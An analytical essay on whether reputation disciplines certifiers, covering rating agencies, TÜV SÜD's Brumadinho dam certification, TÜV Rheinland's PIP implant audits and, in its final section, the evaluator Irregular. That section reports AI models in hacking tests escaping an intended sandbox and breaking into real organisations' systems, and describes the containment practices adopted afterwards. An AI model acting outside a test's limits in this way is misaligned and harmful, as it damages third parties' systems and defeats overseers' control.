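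Moody's could easily afford it by the time it came. In the first quarter of 2025, the company had revenue of $1.9 billion, compared with $2.26 billion in all of 2007, and an adjusted operating margin of 51.7%, according to its *1Q25 Prepared Remarks* (2025). Its ratings business alone had a margin of 64.6% a year earlier (*1Q24 Prepared Remarks*, 2024). Moody's rated $6.6 trillion of debt in 2025, more than in any previous year (*4Q25 Prepared Remarks*).

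The agencies kept earning large rents after one of the worst failures in their industry's history. Their executives now have less reason than before the crisis to worry that a disaster would destroy the firm.

### Ratings required by law

A common reply is that the agencies' record is not a fair test of reputation, because the law obliged investors to use ratings whether they trusted them or not. In 1936 an American regulator barred national banks from holding bonds without investment-grade ratings. From 1975 the SEC tied brokers' capital requirements to the ratings of their securities and accepted ratings only from agencies it recognised. Similar rules followed for money market funds, insurers and banks. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy argued in 1999 that the agencies were really selling "regulatory licences", which would keep their value even if nobody believed the ratings.

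There is good evidence that the licence had value. In 2003 the SEC recognised a fourth agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service. Its ratings then began to affect borrowers' interest rates, most strongly around the line between investment grade and junk, where most of the rules apply. Opp, Opp and Harris (2010) show in a model that agencies usually publish informative ratings but may stop if rules reward high ratings strongly enough, which they expect to happen more readily with complex securities. Gaillard and Harrington name the regulatory use of ratings as one cause of the market's dependence on the agencies, along with the small number of agencies and their business model.

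Regulation cannot be the whole explanation, because corporate bond ratings carried the same legal privileges and held up far better in 2008. A recognised agency could also still lose clients, as S&P did when issuers of commercial mortgage securities stopped hiring it even though it kept its licence.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required American regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules, and Moody's went on to earn record revenue. This is only a partial test, because international bank capital requirements also used ratings, and many investment guidelines and private contracts refer to them. A fund manager whose mandate allows only investment-grade bonds has to follow the agencies' ratings, even after learning in 2008 how wrong they could be.

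## TÜV SÜD and the Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding mining waste near the Brazilian town of Brumadinho collapsed and killed 270 people. Four months earlier, a Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, an inspection company based in Munich, had declared the dam stable. Unlike the rating agencies, which could blame their failure on a national crash that had surprised almost everyone, the subsidiary had vouched for a single structure, and cameras filmed its collapse. For reputation to discipline the certifier, outsiders still had to decide whether it was to blame, and its clients had to care.

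### What the declaration was for

Vale, one of the world's largest producers of iron ore, kept the muddy waste from its Córrego do Feijão mine behind Dam I. Huebner and Taylor (2019) report in *German Firm Quits Safety Inspection Business Following Brazilian Dam Collapse* that successive extensions had raised the dam from 18 metres to 86. It was an upstream dam, so each new wall stood partly on waste already deposited. Chile and Peru have banned this design, which is considered the most dangerous because water can seep under the dam and weaken it.

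Brazil's mining regulator required the owner of a dam like the one at Brumadinho to file a stability declaration twice a year, signed by an engineer. An owner that could not produce one had to stop operating the dam, so an engineer's refusal to sign would have been very expensive for Vale.

A dam's safety factor is the strength of the material in it divided by the load on it. At 1.0, the dam is about to fail. At 1.3, it would fail if the material were about 23% weaker than the engineer had assumed, and at 1.09, if it were about 8% weaker. The true strength is hard to know because engineers infer it from tests at a few points in a large mass of wet waste. Different ways of estimating it can give different safety factors for the same dam.

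### The signature in September 2018

According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany (re role in Brumadinho dam collapse)*, TÜV SÜD's subsidiary reported problems with the dam's drainage in March 2018, and Vale largely ignored its recommendations. The subsidiary's staff then noted that the dam fell short of the necessary safety factor, but they allegedly adopted a new and faulty calculation method that let them declare it safe.

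In May 2018 one of the subsidiary's engineers warned colleagues by email that the dam would probably fall short of the minimum safety factor of 1.3. Strictly speaking, he wrote, they could not then sign, and the mine would have to stop work at once. He expected Vale to press them on whether they would sign anyway. Brazilian investigators obtained the email after the collapse. The engineer told police that a Vale manager did ask whether TÜV SÜD would sign, and that he took the question as pressure, with the contract at risk. The subsidiary calculated a safety factor of 1.09 and signed.

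The email is good evidence that people at the subsidiary expected both a shortfall and pressure from the client. It does not prove that they thought the dam was unsafe when they signed, and they may have sincerely come to prefer the second method. But there is reason for suspicion when engineers switch methods after the first gives an unwelcome result and while the client is waiting. The rating agencies' undocumented adjustments to their models raised the same suspicion.

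TÜV SÜD said in 2019 that the declaration described the dam's condition at the time Vale received it, and that a very comprehensive report came with it. According to Huebner and Taylor, the report warned against operating heavy equipment on the dam. Insurance Journal's *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims About Safety* (2022) describes how the mud crushed a dining hall for Vale's workers. Vale had more information than a simple pass, but the people below the dam did not, and the report's reservations did not protect the workers eating there.

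### When a certifier refuses

TÜV SÜD's subsidiary could not be sure that refusing to certify the dam would close the mine, because Vale could look for another certifier. In April 2022 the SEC (2022) charged Vale with misleading investors about the dam, alleging that since 2016 the company had manipulated safety audits and obtained fraudulent stability certificates. The complaint also accuses Vale of removing auditors who threatened its ability to obtain stability certificates. According to Brazilian prosecutors, one was Potamos, an engineering consultancy that had calculated a safety factor of only 1.06. Vale denied the SEC's allegations, and the case ended in March 2023 with Vale paying $55.9 million, according to a database at NYU Law.

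An owner that can replace its certifier may get a bad dam approved even if most certifiers are careful. Suppose a dam should not be certified, but each certifier independently has a 20% chance of approving it through error, optimism or pressure. If the owner has to accept the first certifier's decision, the chance of approval is 20%. If it can try up to five certifiers, the chance rises to 67%.

Borrowers gain the same advantage when they shop for credit ratings, but investors can at least see which agencies have not rated a bond, while residents below a dam have no way of knowing that its owner has dropped an engineering firm, or why.

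A certifier that refuses to certify a dam loses the fee and risks losing the client's other work, which is considerable for a company with as many dams as Vale. Since the refusal is private, the certifier earns no public credit for it. The refusal may not protect anyone if a competitor signs a month later. A rule that sent every refusal to the regulator, or published it, would give owners much less reason to keep asking other certifiers.

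No single client in Brazil can have been worth a disaster to TÜV SÜD as a whole, since the group's revenue was already €2.2 billion in 2015, according to its *Annual Report 2015*. But the engineers who dealt with Vale worked for the Brazilian subsidiary, where Vale must have mattered far more. Arthur Andersen's Houston office was in much the same position with Enron.

### The operator's fault, or the certifier's

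TÜV SÜD has blamed Vale from the start. "The operator is responsible for safety, and that is Vale," its chief executive, Axel Stepken, told Huebner and Taylor. He said nobody knew what had happened between September 2018 and January 2019, and mentioned heavy equipment and detonations as possibilities. Brazilian police had said that there were controlled explosions at the mine every day and that these might have contributed.

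An expert panel with high-quality video of the collapse answered some of this in December 2019. Its *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure* (Robertson, de Melo and colleagues, 2019) rejected the theory that blasting had triggered the collapse, according to CIM Magazine's *An unhappy anniversary*. The panel blamed a combination of factors that included a steep slope and a high water level (The Chemical Engineer's *Several factors led to fatal Brazil dam collapse, reports expert panel*). A certifier could have seen at least the slope in September.

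The panel also found that the dam had shown no apparent signs of distress and that Vale's monitoring had detected no significant deformation. This counts in TÜV SÜD's favor, because nobody could have predicted the collapse by watching the dam. But it also makes the stability calculation more important, because without visible warning, people downstream depend on an engineer being willing to act on an unfavorable result.

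The panel did not say who should have acted differently, but this means little because Vale had commissioned it. Brazil's National Mining Agency concluded that Vale had withheld information that could have prevented the disaster. In its complaint, the SEC alleged that Vale concealed material information from its safety auditors and knowingly used unreliable laboratory data. If so, Vale deceived TÜV SÜD as well as pressuring it, and TÜV SÜD deserves less of the blame. Vale's deception is less of an excuse where the subsidiary itself doubted the safety factor, because those doubts arose from figures it already had.

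An auditor can partly defend itself by pointing to its client's dishonesty, as EY also could after Wirecard. This defence can protect even a lax auditor if the client behaved worse.

### Nearly eight years without a judgment

About a year after the dam collapsed, Brazilian prosecutors charged 11 current or former Vale employees and five people from TÜV SÜD with homicide, according to CIM Magazine. They charged TÜV SÜD itself with environmental crimes, according to Insurance Journal's *TÜV SÜD Hit by ‘Significant Damages’ Claim in Germany Over 2019 Brazil* (2021).

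The trial opened only on 23 February 2026, in Belo Horizonte. Sixteen people face charges that include 272 counts of homicide, two of them for unborn children, according to ECCHR's *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026). ECCHR, a human rights organisation in Berlin, is a party to the dispute. In October 2019 it joined relatives of the dead in filing a criminal complaint in Germany against TÜV SÜD and one of its employees. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Deadly dam breach near Brumadhinho* lists negligent homicide and private bribery among the accusations. In May 2026 the Munich prosecutors said they expected to finish investigating by the end of the year or early in 2027, after which they would still have to decide whether to charge anyone.

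The civil case is also in Munich, where TÜV SÜD has its headquarters, but the court has to apply Brazilian law. The municipality of Brumadinho and relatives of one victim, a 30-year-old engineer at Vale, sued in October 2019. At the first hearing, in September 2021, one of TÜV SÜD's lawyers said, "It is the operator of the dam who is responsible for its stability." The company's lawyers also pointed out that Vale had agreed to pay €6 billion in damages (Hübner, 2021, *Germany's TÜV Süd "shirking responsibility" over 2019 Brazil dam burst, court hears*). TÜV SÜD says it is convinced that it has "no legal responsibility for the Brumadinho dam failure" and believes that its subsidiary and Vale complied with the local laws and standards of the time.

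More than 1,100 further claimants joined the lawsuit in February 2022 (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD lawsuit in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*). By May 2026, about 1,400 claimants were seeking some €600 million, according to *Brumadinho case advances in Germany as court hearing scheduled for May* (2026) by their law firm, Pogust Goodhead. A few days later, the firm put the number of claimants above 1,500.

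Three days of hearings that month dealt mainly with Brazilian liability law, which a court-appointed expert explained. The court then announced that it would hear a technical expert and witnesses, including TÜV SÜD employees (Pogust Goodhead's *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026)). The claimants' lawyers called this progress, but after almost seven years the court had yet to examine the central question of what the engineers knew. Nascimento (2026) reported on 1 December 2026, in *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos*, that the engineers who had certified the dam were to testify in Munich.

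A comparable ruling on Brumadinho could easily take several more years. In 2015 another Brazilian mining dam, owned by Samarco, collapsed at Mariana and killed 19 people. An appeals court convicted Samarco and three former managers in September 2026, almost 11 years later, while the acquittals of Vale and the mining company BHP stood (Fonseca 2026, *Samarco Convicted on Appeal Over the Mariana Dam Collapse*). At that pace, the Brumadinho ruling would come near the end of 2029, more than 11 years after the signature.

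The delay affects reputation as well as compensation. Few of ChuoAoyama's clients left before a regulator confirmed that the audit firm was at fault. A company that hires TÜV SÜD today can correctly say that no court has found TÜV SÜD liable for the collapse. If a court eventually does, companies choosing an inspector will be judging a firm whose managers, and perhaps methods, have changed since 2018.

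### What TÜV SÜD has lost

TÜV SÜD stopped certifying dams in 2019 and so lost all future income from that work, but apparently little else. In August 2019 Stepken said that the disaster had not reduced the company's order intake and that revenue from other business was level with the year before. As chief executive he had an incentive to say this, but the later accounts support him. The figures below come from TÜV SÜD's latest annual report, *Geschäftsbericht 2025*.

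| Year | Revenue (€ million) | Average staff (full-time equivalents) | Operating profit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,667 | 23,220 | 8.4% |
| 2022 | 2,863 | 23,957 | 6.8% |
| 2023 | 3,139 | 25,023 | 6.9% |
| 2024 | 3,429 | 26,529 | 6.3% |
| 2025 | 3,639 | 27,974 | 5.9% |

Revenue grew by 36% and staff by 20% in these four years. Over a longer period, revenue grew by about 7% a year from 2011 to 2015, 3% a year from 2015 to 2021, and 8% a year after that. A penalty for Brumadinho can explain at most part of the slower growth from 2015 to 2021, because that period also includes the three years before the collapse and the first two years of the pandemic.

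Profit is a better measure of the penalty than revenue, because TÜV SÜD would have had to cut its prices if clients had trusted it less after 2019, and its margin should have shrunk soon afterwards. The margin was higher in 2021 than in 2015, when it was 7.3%. It has fallen since 2021, but the company mentions higher staff costs and large IT projects, which are more plausible causes than a delayed reaction to the dam.

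None of this shows that clients approved of what happened in Brazil. Many of them buy unrelated services, such as car tests or laboratory checks on electrical products. They may also need a certificate mainly because a regulator or customer asks for one, and one from TÜV SÜD is enough if that regulator or customer still accepts it. People who live below a dam care much more about careful inspection, but they have never been TÜV SÜD's customers.

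The lawsuits threaten TÜV SÜD more than the loss of clients does. In its first annual report after the collapse, the company estimated damages, legal bills and other costs at about €100 million, and Pontes reported that it had set this amount aside. *Brumadinho dam collapse now two years old* (Rodrigues, 2021) reported that the company had set aside €28.5 million for defence and legal costs two years after the collapse. At the end of 2025, its provisions for litigation and damages, most of them for the dam, were €59.3 million, or about six days' revenue.

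These provisions exclude liabilities that TÜV SÜD considers merely possible, so they are not a forecast of what it will pay. The company declines to estimate those liabilities because doing so could hurt its position in court. If the Munich claimants won the full €600 million, the award would equal almost three years' operating profit and about 30% of the group's equity. TÜV SÜD could probably survive that, since it earned about €770 million in net profit from 2021 to 2025, while the case was pending.

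TÜV SÜD warns that its Brazilian subsidiary and the subsidiary's immediate parent company could fail if courts hold them liable and their shareholders provide no further money. The group could therefore limit its losses in Brazil by withholding that money, but not in Munich, where the claimants are suing the group's parent company. Insurers also bear a small part of the cost.

TÜV SÜD's managers seem to worry about the company's reputation. A special committee of its supervisory board met five times in 2025 to deal with the disaster, and the company checks offers for reputational risk before it accepts a job. Such checks can make a certifier more careful, but they can also lead it to avoid dangerous structures altogether, as TÜV SÜD did with dams. The dams still need certifying, and the work may go to firms with less reputation to lose.

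## TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants

French courts have found TÜV Rheinland negligent for certifying a manufacturer that filled breast implants with industrial silicone, but German courts have dismissed every claim against it over the same implants. TÜV Rheinland, based in Cologne, competes with TÜV SÜD, which certified the Brumadinho dam. The two companies share only the name TÜV, a German abbreviation for "technical inspection association."

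### A certifier chosen by the manufacturer

Breast implants cannot be sold in the European Union without a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that the product meets European safety rules. For high-risk devices, an outside certifier called a notified body must first assess the manufacturer. Member states designate these bodies, many of which are private companies. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, and a certificate from any of them is valid throughout the European market. About 80 of them covered medical devices in 2012, so a manufacturer that disliked one could apply to many others.

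Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France, chose TÜV Rheinland as its auditor. In October 1997 TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system, its procedures for designing, making and checking implants. In March 2004, after the EU had moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV Rheinland also approved the design file, which specified a medical-grade gel sold as NuSil. By then PIP had been using a different gel for well over a year. A criminal investigation found that the fraud began in October 2002, the month TÜV Rheinland renewed its first approval, according to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court. The gel PIP used was industrial silicone, which was seven times cheaper, Medical Xpress (2017) reported.

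TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach of the rules, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors. TÜV Rheinland told PIP's managers when its auditors were coming, and PIP's staff then hid its unapproved gel. PIP also deleted its purchases of the gel from its computer records. The auditors did not test the implants, because their job was to check that PIP followed its approved procedures.

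### The inspection of March 2010

Two months after TÜV Rheinland's last visit, French inspectors found the wrong gel in PIP's implants. *Situation update of the controls regarding the poly implant prothèse company* (2020), a report by the French medicines regulator ANSM, says that reports of problems with the implants had risen, a surgeon had raised the alarm, and someone had denounced the company. In response, the regulator summoned PIP, found some of its answers inconsistent and asked for an inspection.

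The regulator had warnings that TÜV Rheinland may not have had. Surgeons reported ruptured implants to the health authorities, and TÜV Rheinland told the French courts that the rules did not entitle it to receive those reports. TÜV Rheinland did not send its own annual reports on PIP to the regulator. Until 2009 the regulator followed PIP only through the incident reports, which gave it no significant cause for alarm.

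PIP went into liquidation two weeks after the inspection, and its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later received a four-year prison sentence for fraud. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, the regulator estimated that about 30,000 women in France and 300,000 worldwide had the implants, and it counted more than 7,500 ruptures and 3,000 adverse effects. Other estimates go up to 400,000 women. More than 18,000 Frenchwomen had their implants removed, many of which had not ruptured. The French government had asked surgeons to suggest removal even to women with no sign of damage, according to ANSM's *Situation update on checking procedures* (2020).

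A British report in 2012 found that PIP implants ruptured at twice the rate of other brands, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). The difference was hard to see at first. TÜV Rheinland argued in court that from 2002 to 2007 the cumulative rate of reported ruptures was about 0.04%, or four per 10,000 implants, which was in line with other manufacturers, and that it rose only at the end of 2009.

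### What a certifier owes a patient

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the fraud came out. Since PIP was insolvent, she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that TÜV Rheinland's auditors could have learned from PIP's delivery notes and invoices that PIP was not using the approved silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what European law required of a notified body.

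In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the purpose of a notified body's work is to protect patients, even though the manufacturer hires it. The body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if there is evidence that a device may break the rules, it must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. National law determines whether a patient can claim damages when it fails to do so.

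Under this rule, a certifier that reads fewer records is less likely to find evidence that would oblige it to read more. TÜV Rheinland argued in the French proceedings that only facts a notified body actually knew could count as warning signs. Had the courts accepted this, a certifier would have been safer from lawsuits if its auditors knew less. Arruñada had made a similar point about accountants who avoid finding what they would rather not report.

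The Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017 (DW, *German firm 'not liable' over leaky breast implants*, 2017). According to a company statement carried by EuropaWire (2023), the regional court in Darmstadt dismissed the last German claim in September 2023, and courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain have also rejected claims.

French courts took ten years to settle whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held the company liable in November 2013. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that ruling in July 2015, finding that the company had committed no fault (Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP* (2015)). In October 2018 the Cour de cassation overturned the reversal because, according to a government reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the appeal judges had not asked whether PIP's accounts would have shown that it was buying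 far too little NuSil gel for the number of implants it sold. In February 2021 the Aix court ruled on a second group of claims and this time found TÜV Rheinland negligent. The Cour de cassation upheld that finding in May 2023.

### The gel that PIP did not buy

PIP deleted the industrial gel from its purchasing records but did not add fake purchases of NuSil to replace it. The criminal investigation found that PIP's purchases of NuSil fell sharply from 2002 and that it bought none in 2004. That year it made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain NuSil, as many as in the previous three years.

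TÜV Rheinland's auditors told investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit, and they had checked PIP's purchasing department at audits from November 2004 onwards. The Aix court held that when a product was already suspected of endangering patients, a certifier had to check where the raw materials came from, including by examining the manufacturer's materials accounts. The court considered the missing purchases an obvious anomaly that called for an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP hid the gel only when it expected auditors. Asking NuSil's supplier how much it had delivered would also have exposed it.

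TÜV Rheinland objected that the comparison was much harder than it looked. PIP bought many raw materials for several kinds of implant. An auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one gel, work out how much of it the finished implants needed, and allow for stocks and cancelled orders. Audits work by sampling, and no auditor would do all this unless something had made them suspicious.

Hindsight makes the case against TÜV Rheinland look stronger, since everyone now knows which of PIP's many purchases mattered. But it matters much less here than it would if PIP had bought somewhat too little gel, because PIP bought none of its main ingredient in a year when it made an unusually large number of implants. Old stock was the only innocent explanation, and an auditor could have asked to see it.

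TÜV Rheinland's main defence is that PIP deceived it along with everyone else. Its *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* points out that the criminal courts found the company to be a victim of the fraud, a finding that became final in 2018. That does not contradict the finding of negligence, because auditors who were deceived could still have been careless. The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that the Toulon court held the company liable in 2013 whether or not PIP had deceived it. *French PIP/TÜV decision*, by the law firm CMS, concludes that a manufacturer's fraud may not excuse a notified body if a thorough inspection would have uncovered it.

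If PIP had also forged invoices for NuSil, a careful certifier could have missed the fraud. It would have left the same public record as TÜV Rheinland, of renewed certificates and 13 inspections that found nothing wrong. Outsiders could tell whether the certifier had been careful only from PIP's purchasing records and the auditors' own accounts of their work, which they had because the police investigated PIP. This may help explain why the same argument about invoices failed in Germany but succeeded in France, where the judges relied heavily on the criminal investigation.

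The conflicting judgments also let TÜV Rheinland's clients choose which to believe. France's highest civil court confirmed that the company had been negligent, but in the same year the company could announce that German courts had unanimously found it had fulfilled its duties.

### What the negligence cost

The amounts in the French judgments are mostly provisional, and some are still in dispute. In January 2017 the Toulon court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €3,000 each to about 20,000 women, a total of €60 million. On appeal, the judges accepted 13,456 claimants and rejected 6,205 who had not shown that they had the certified model, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021).

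In 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of negligence but struck out the order to compensate the women. The appeal court had held TÜV Rheinland responsible for implants sold since April 2001, although the fraud began only in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. A woman who received her implants in 2003 cannot claim that a better audit in 2004 would have protected her. The Lyon appeal court has to decide what TÜV Rheinland owes. In a separate case, the Paris appeal court held the company liable only from September 2006 to April 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

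In January 2023 the Toulon court awarded €2,500 each to 7,000 more women, a total of €17.5 million (La Nación's *Tribunal francés condena a indemizar a otras 7.000 demandantes por prótesis PIP*). A month later the Aix appeal court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555, which their lawyers expected to serve as a benchmark (Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023)). A judgment reported in January 2024 added more than €10 million (Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024)).

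If each of the 13,456 women received the average award of €16,555, TÜV Rheinland would owe about €223 million, roughly its operating profit for 2024 (€214.8 million). The same award to 400,000 women would come to €6.6 billion, more than twice its annual revenue. In 2013, The Independent mentioned a theoretical figure of more than €6 billion. With claims failing in four countries, the company is very unlikely to face a bill close to that size.

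France's highest civil court confirmed the negligence 18.5 years after the November 2004 audit. At 5% interest, that delay reduces the deterrent value of any damages by almost 60%.

The scandal does not seem to have done lasting harm to TÜV Rheinland's business. Its revenue of €2.71 billion in 2024 was roughly double that of the early 2010s, and its operating margin of 7.9% was higher than TÜV SÜD's. The company could have lost medical clients without this showing in group revenue, but it stayed in that business, and in 2019 it became one of the first notified bodies to qualify under the EU's stricter new rules. Device manufacturers had little reason to leave because a certificate from TÜV Rheinland gives them the same legal right to sell as any other. Patients are likely to see no sign of the certifier except a four-digit number beside the CE mark.

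### Stricter rules for notified bodies

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, passed in 2017 and in force for most purposes since May 2021, closes the gaps that PIP used. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer of higher-risk devices at least once every five years. Under this rule, PIP would have faced at least one such visit during its seven and a half years of fraud. For devices in the highest risk class, the notified body must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities a manufacturer buys match the number of devices it makes. TÜV Rheinland had told the French courts that nobody could expect this comparison of quantities without a reason for suspicion.

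The regulation also made every notified body apply for a new designation. Experts from the European Commission and other member states help assess them, and national authorities monitor them afterwards. Only 20 had qualified when the new rules took effect, but about 50 have now.

This is discipline by a regulator, because a notified body that skips its unannounced visits can lose its designation even if no patient has been harmed and its clients are satisfied. Fewer competitors may increase the rents it stands to lose, as McLennan and Park's model requires, but now an authority that can inspect its files decides whether it loses them.

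Manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers, but they can no longer switch certifiers as quietly. A manufacturer applying to a new notified body must disclose any earlier application that the manufacturer withdrew or another body refused. Notified bodies must also inform one another of withdrawn applications. Such a rule would have made it harder for Vale to replace its certifiers in Brazil.

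There are now fewer notified bodies, and they could not assess existing devices fast enough, so in 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines for many of those devices to the end of 2027 or 2028. An authority that wants to close a careless notified body has to consider who would take over its certificates, much as audit regulators must when they punish one of the Big Four.

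## Irregular and the AI tests that reached real systems in 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that their AI models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests. All four had used the same AI evaluation company, Irregular. Unlike the failures of the Brumadinho dam and the PIP implants, this one left little doubt about whose tests had gone wrong and became public within months, yet Irregular's clients appear to have stayed.

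Developers hire Irregular to measure how well an unreleased model can hack, so that they know what safeguards it needs. The company is based in Tel Aviv and used to be called Pattern Labs. In September 2025 it raised $80 million at a reported valuation of $450 million, according to ComplexDiscovery, and Irregular (2025) reported annual revenue in the millions. A year later it had 50 employees.

In theory, reputation should discipline Irregular better than it disciplined Arthur Andersen. Its founders, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, still run it, so the people who decide how carefully it works also have a lot to lose if clients leave. It has only a few clients, all large and expert. If four developers each supplied a quarter of its revenue, losing one would cost it 25%, whereas Enron's fees were 1.3% of Andersen's American revenue.

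### Closed tests with an open connection

The test machines were connected to the internet, although Anthropic and OpenAI understood that they would not be, and the models had been told they had no access. In a few runs, models went beyond the simulation and entered real organisations' systems. One exercise involved a made-up company whose name turned out to match a real website.

The known harm was limited. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes one model that reached a database with several hundred rows of real data and another whose harmful code ran on 15 real systems. A Meta model changed a website's database, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Doyle's *Gemini Crosses The Line In Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google confirmed its Gemini model had accessed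 the systems of three companies. Google said the model stopped each time it identified the company as real.

Another incident, which did not involve Irregular, became public in the same weeks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given models internet access in its own tests, and some models acted outside the limits of the exercise. OpenAI (2026) says that the institute's security monitoring detected unusual activity on 28 July, three days after the test began, and that the institute contained it within about an hour. By contrast, the fault in Irregular's tests went unnoticed for about six months.

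### A client went looking

The fault came to light only after a third company, OpenAI, disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a closed test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 July Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. By the next day it had found three incidents in Irregular's tests, and it notified Irregular on 27 July. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

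Press accounts are unclear about who notified whom. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) says that Irregular notified four developers in late July. Anthropic's account of its own case contradicts this, but OpenAI confirms that Irregular notified it on 29 July. Most likely, Anthropic alerted Irregular, which then warned its other clients within days.

| Developer | When it learned of the incidents | When the public learned |
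|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 July, from its own search | 30 July, and 9 September for a fourth incident |
| OpenAI | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August |
| Meta | Late July, from Irregular | Early August |
| Google | Late July, from Irregular | 18 September |

Clients could easily have missed the fault. Only six of the runs in Anthropic's first review involved a break-in. Irregular's August account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. At that rate, a test of 3,000 simulations would have at most a 26% chance of containing an incident, so a client who checked only for break-ins would have found nothing wrong in most such tests. Checking whether the machines were connected to the internet would have been far more reliable.

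Developers had the records of their models' behaviour but seldom read all of them. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and only after the evaluations had ended. Its deliberate search in July missed a fourth incident, from January, which the company found in August while gathering records for an outside investigation. It then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

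### What Irregular would not say

In *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) reported on 7 August that Irregular had declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients. A spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and that there were "no current open issues".

Google was another affected client. It had known about its incidents since July but, according to Willison, disclosed them only after the Wall Street Journal contacted it, and said it had not considered them worth disclosing. Irregular said in its August account that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", although Google had made none. Later in the account, Irregular referred to "some of the relevant parties", so the earlier wording may have been careless, but a reader would reasonably have concluded that the list of affected clients was complete.

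Irregular had a commercial reason for this silence. An evaluator sees its clients' unreleased models and must keep secrets. Naming Google in August might have improved Irregular's public reputation, but it could have alarmed the developers that pay for its tests.

The August account also makes the fault sound narrower than Anthropic's does. Irregular traced the issue to a single evaluation scenario, in which a company's name led models to attack a real website. Anthropic had already said that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario, so the name cannot explain the other two. All three involved an open internet connection.

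Irregular blamed "human oversight" for its failure to spot the matching name. According to EconoTimes, Lahav told Bloomberg in November that the company had not configured the isolation controls for the tests, and cited time pressure. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation with thousands of simulations.

Anthropic was gentle with Irregular. It described a misunderstanding between the two companies and said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". In September it put more of the blame on its models, concluding that they had acted recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic accepted part of the blame voluntarily, whereas TÜV SÜD had to argue after Brumadinho that its client was responsible. OpenAI attributed its own incident to a misconfigured test environment but said it appreciated Irregular's partnership.

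### The clients stayed

When OpenAI disclosed its incident, it said it would keep working closely with Irregular. Anthropic thanked Irregular and looked forward to their "joint work on security". None of the four developers has announced dropping Irregular.

Nevo told Globes, in *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm* (2026), that Irregular had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had become stronger. He said this before Google's incidents became public. Like the chief executive of TÜV SÜD in 2019, he had a strong incentive to say so, and Irregular, as a private company, does not have to publish accounts that would let outsiders check.

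Nevo's claim that clients stayed has some independent support. After the incidents, Irregular published *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation of a new OpenAI model that it had carried out with OpenAI, so at least one affected client still trusted Irregular to test a leading model. The model solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for an earlier OpenAI model. The published result was not a simple endorsement, since Irregular warned that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

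Nevo's evidence that the business had grown is weaker. He said that Google and OpenAI "have become our clients", but both relationships began before the public knew of any fault, so they don't show that the scandal brought in new customers. Irregular had named OpenAI as a partner in September 2025, and Google's incidents happened in a test that Irregular ran in May 2026.

Investors do not seem to have been deterred either. Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported on 23 September that the company was negotiating a new round led by Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital. The round was not final, but at that valuation Irregular's value would have more than tripled in a year that included the scandal.

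Irregular's valuation is the closest equivalent here to the share prices in the accounting cases, but it is a much weaker measure of trust because it rose over a whole year in which models became much better at hacking and developers had more reason to test them. Without the incidents, Irregular might have been worth $2 billion. The publicity may also have helped by introducing the company to new people, and Nevo says it attracted job applicants.

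### New conditions for every tester

Anthropic, a client, responded by pausing outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. It resumed them only after drawing up practices for evaluators, and it asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to them. Under these practices, the test environment should have no internet access by default, and evaluators should verify this before each evaluation. They should also instruct the model on what it may and may not attack, and a monitor should end any run that goes outside those limits. OpenAI, another client, said it would review how it handles outside testing, including requests for internet access.

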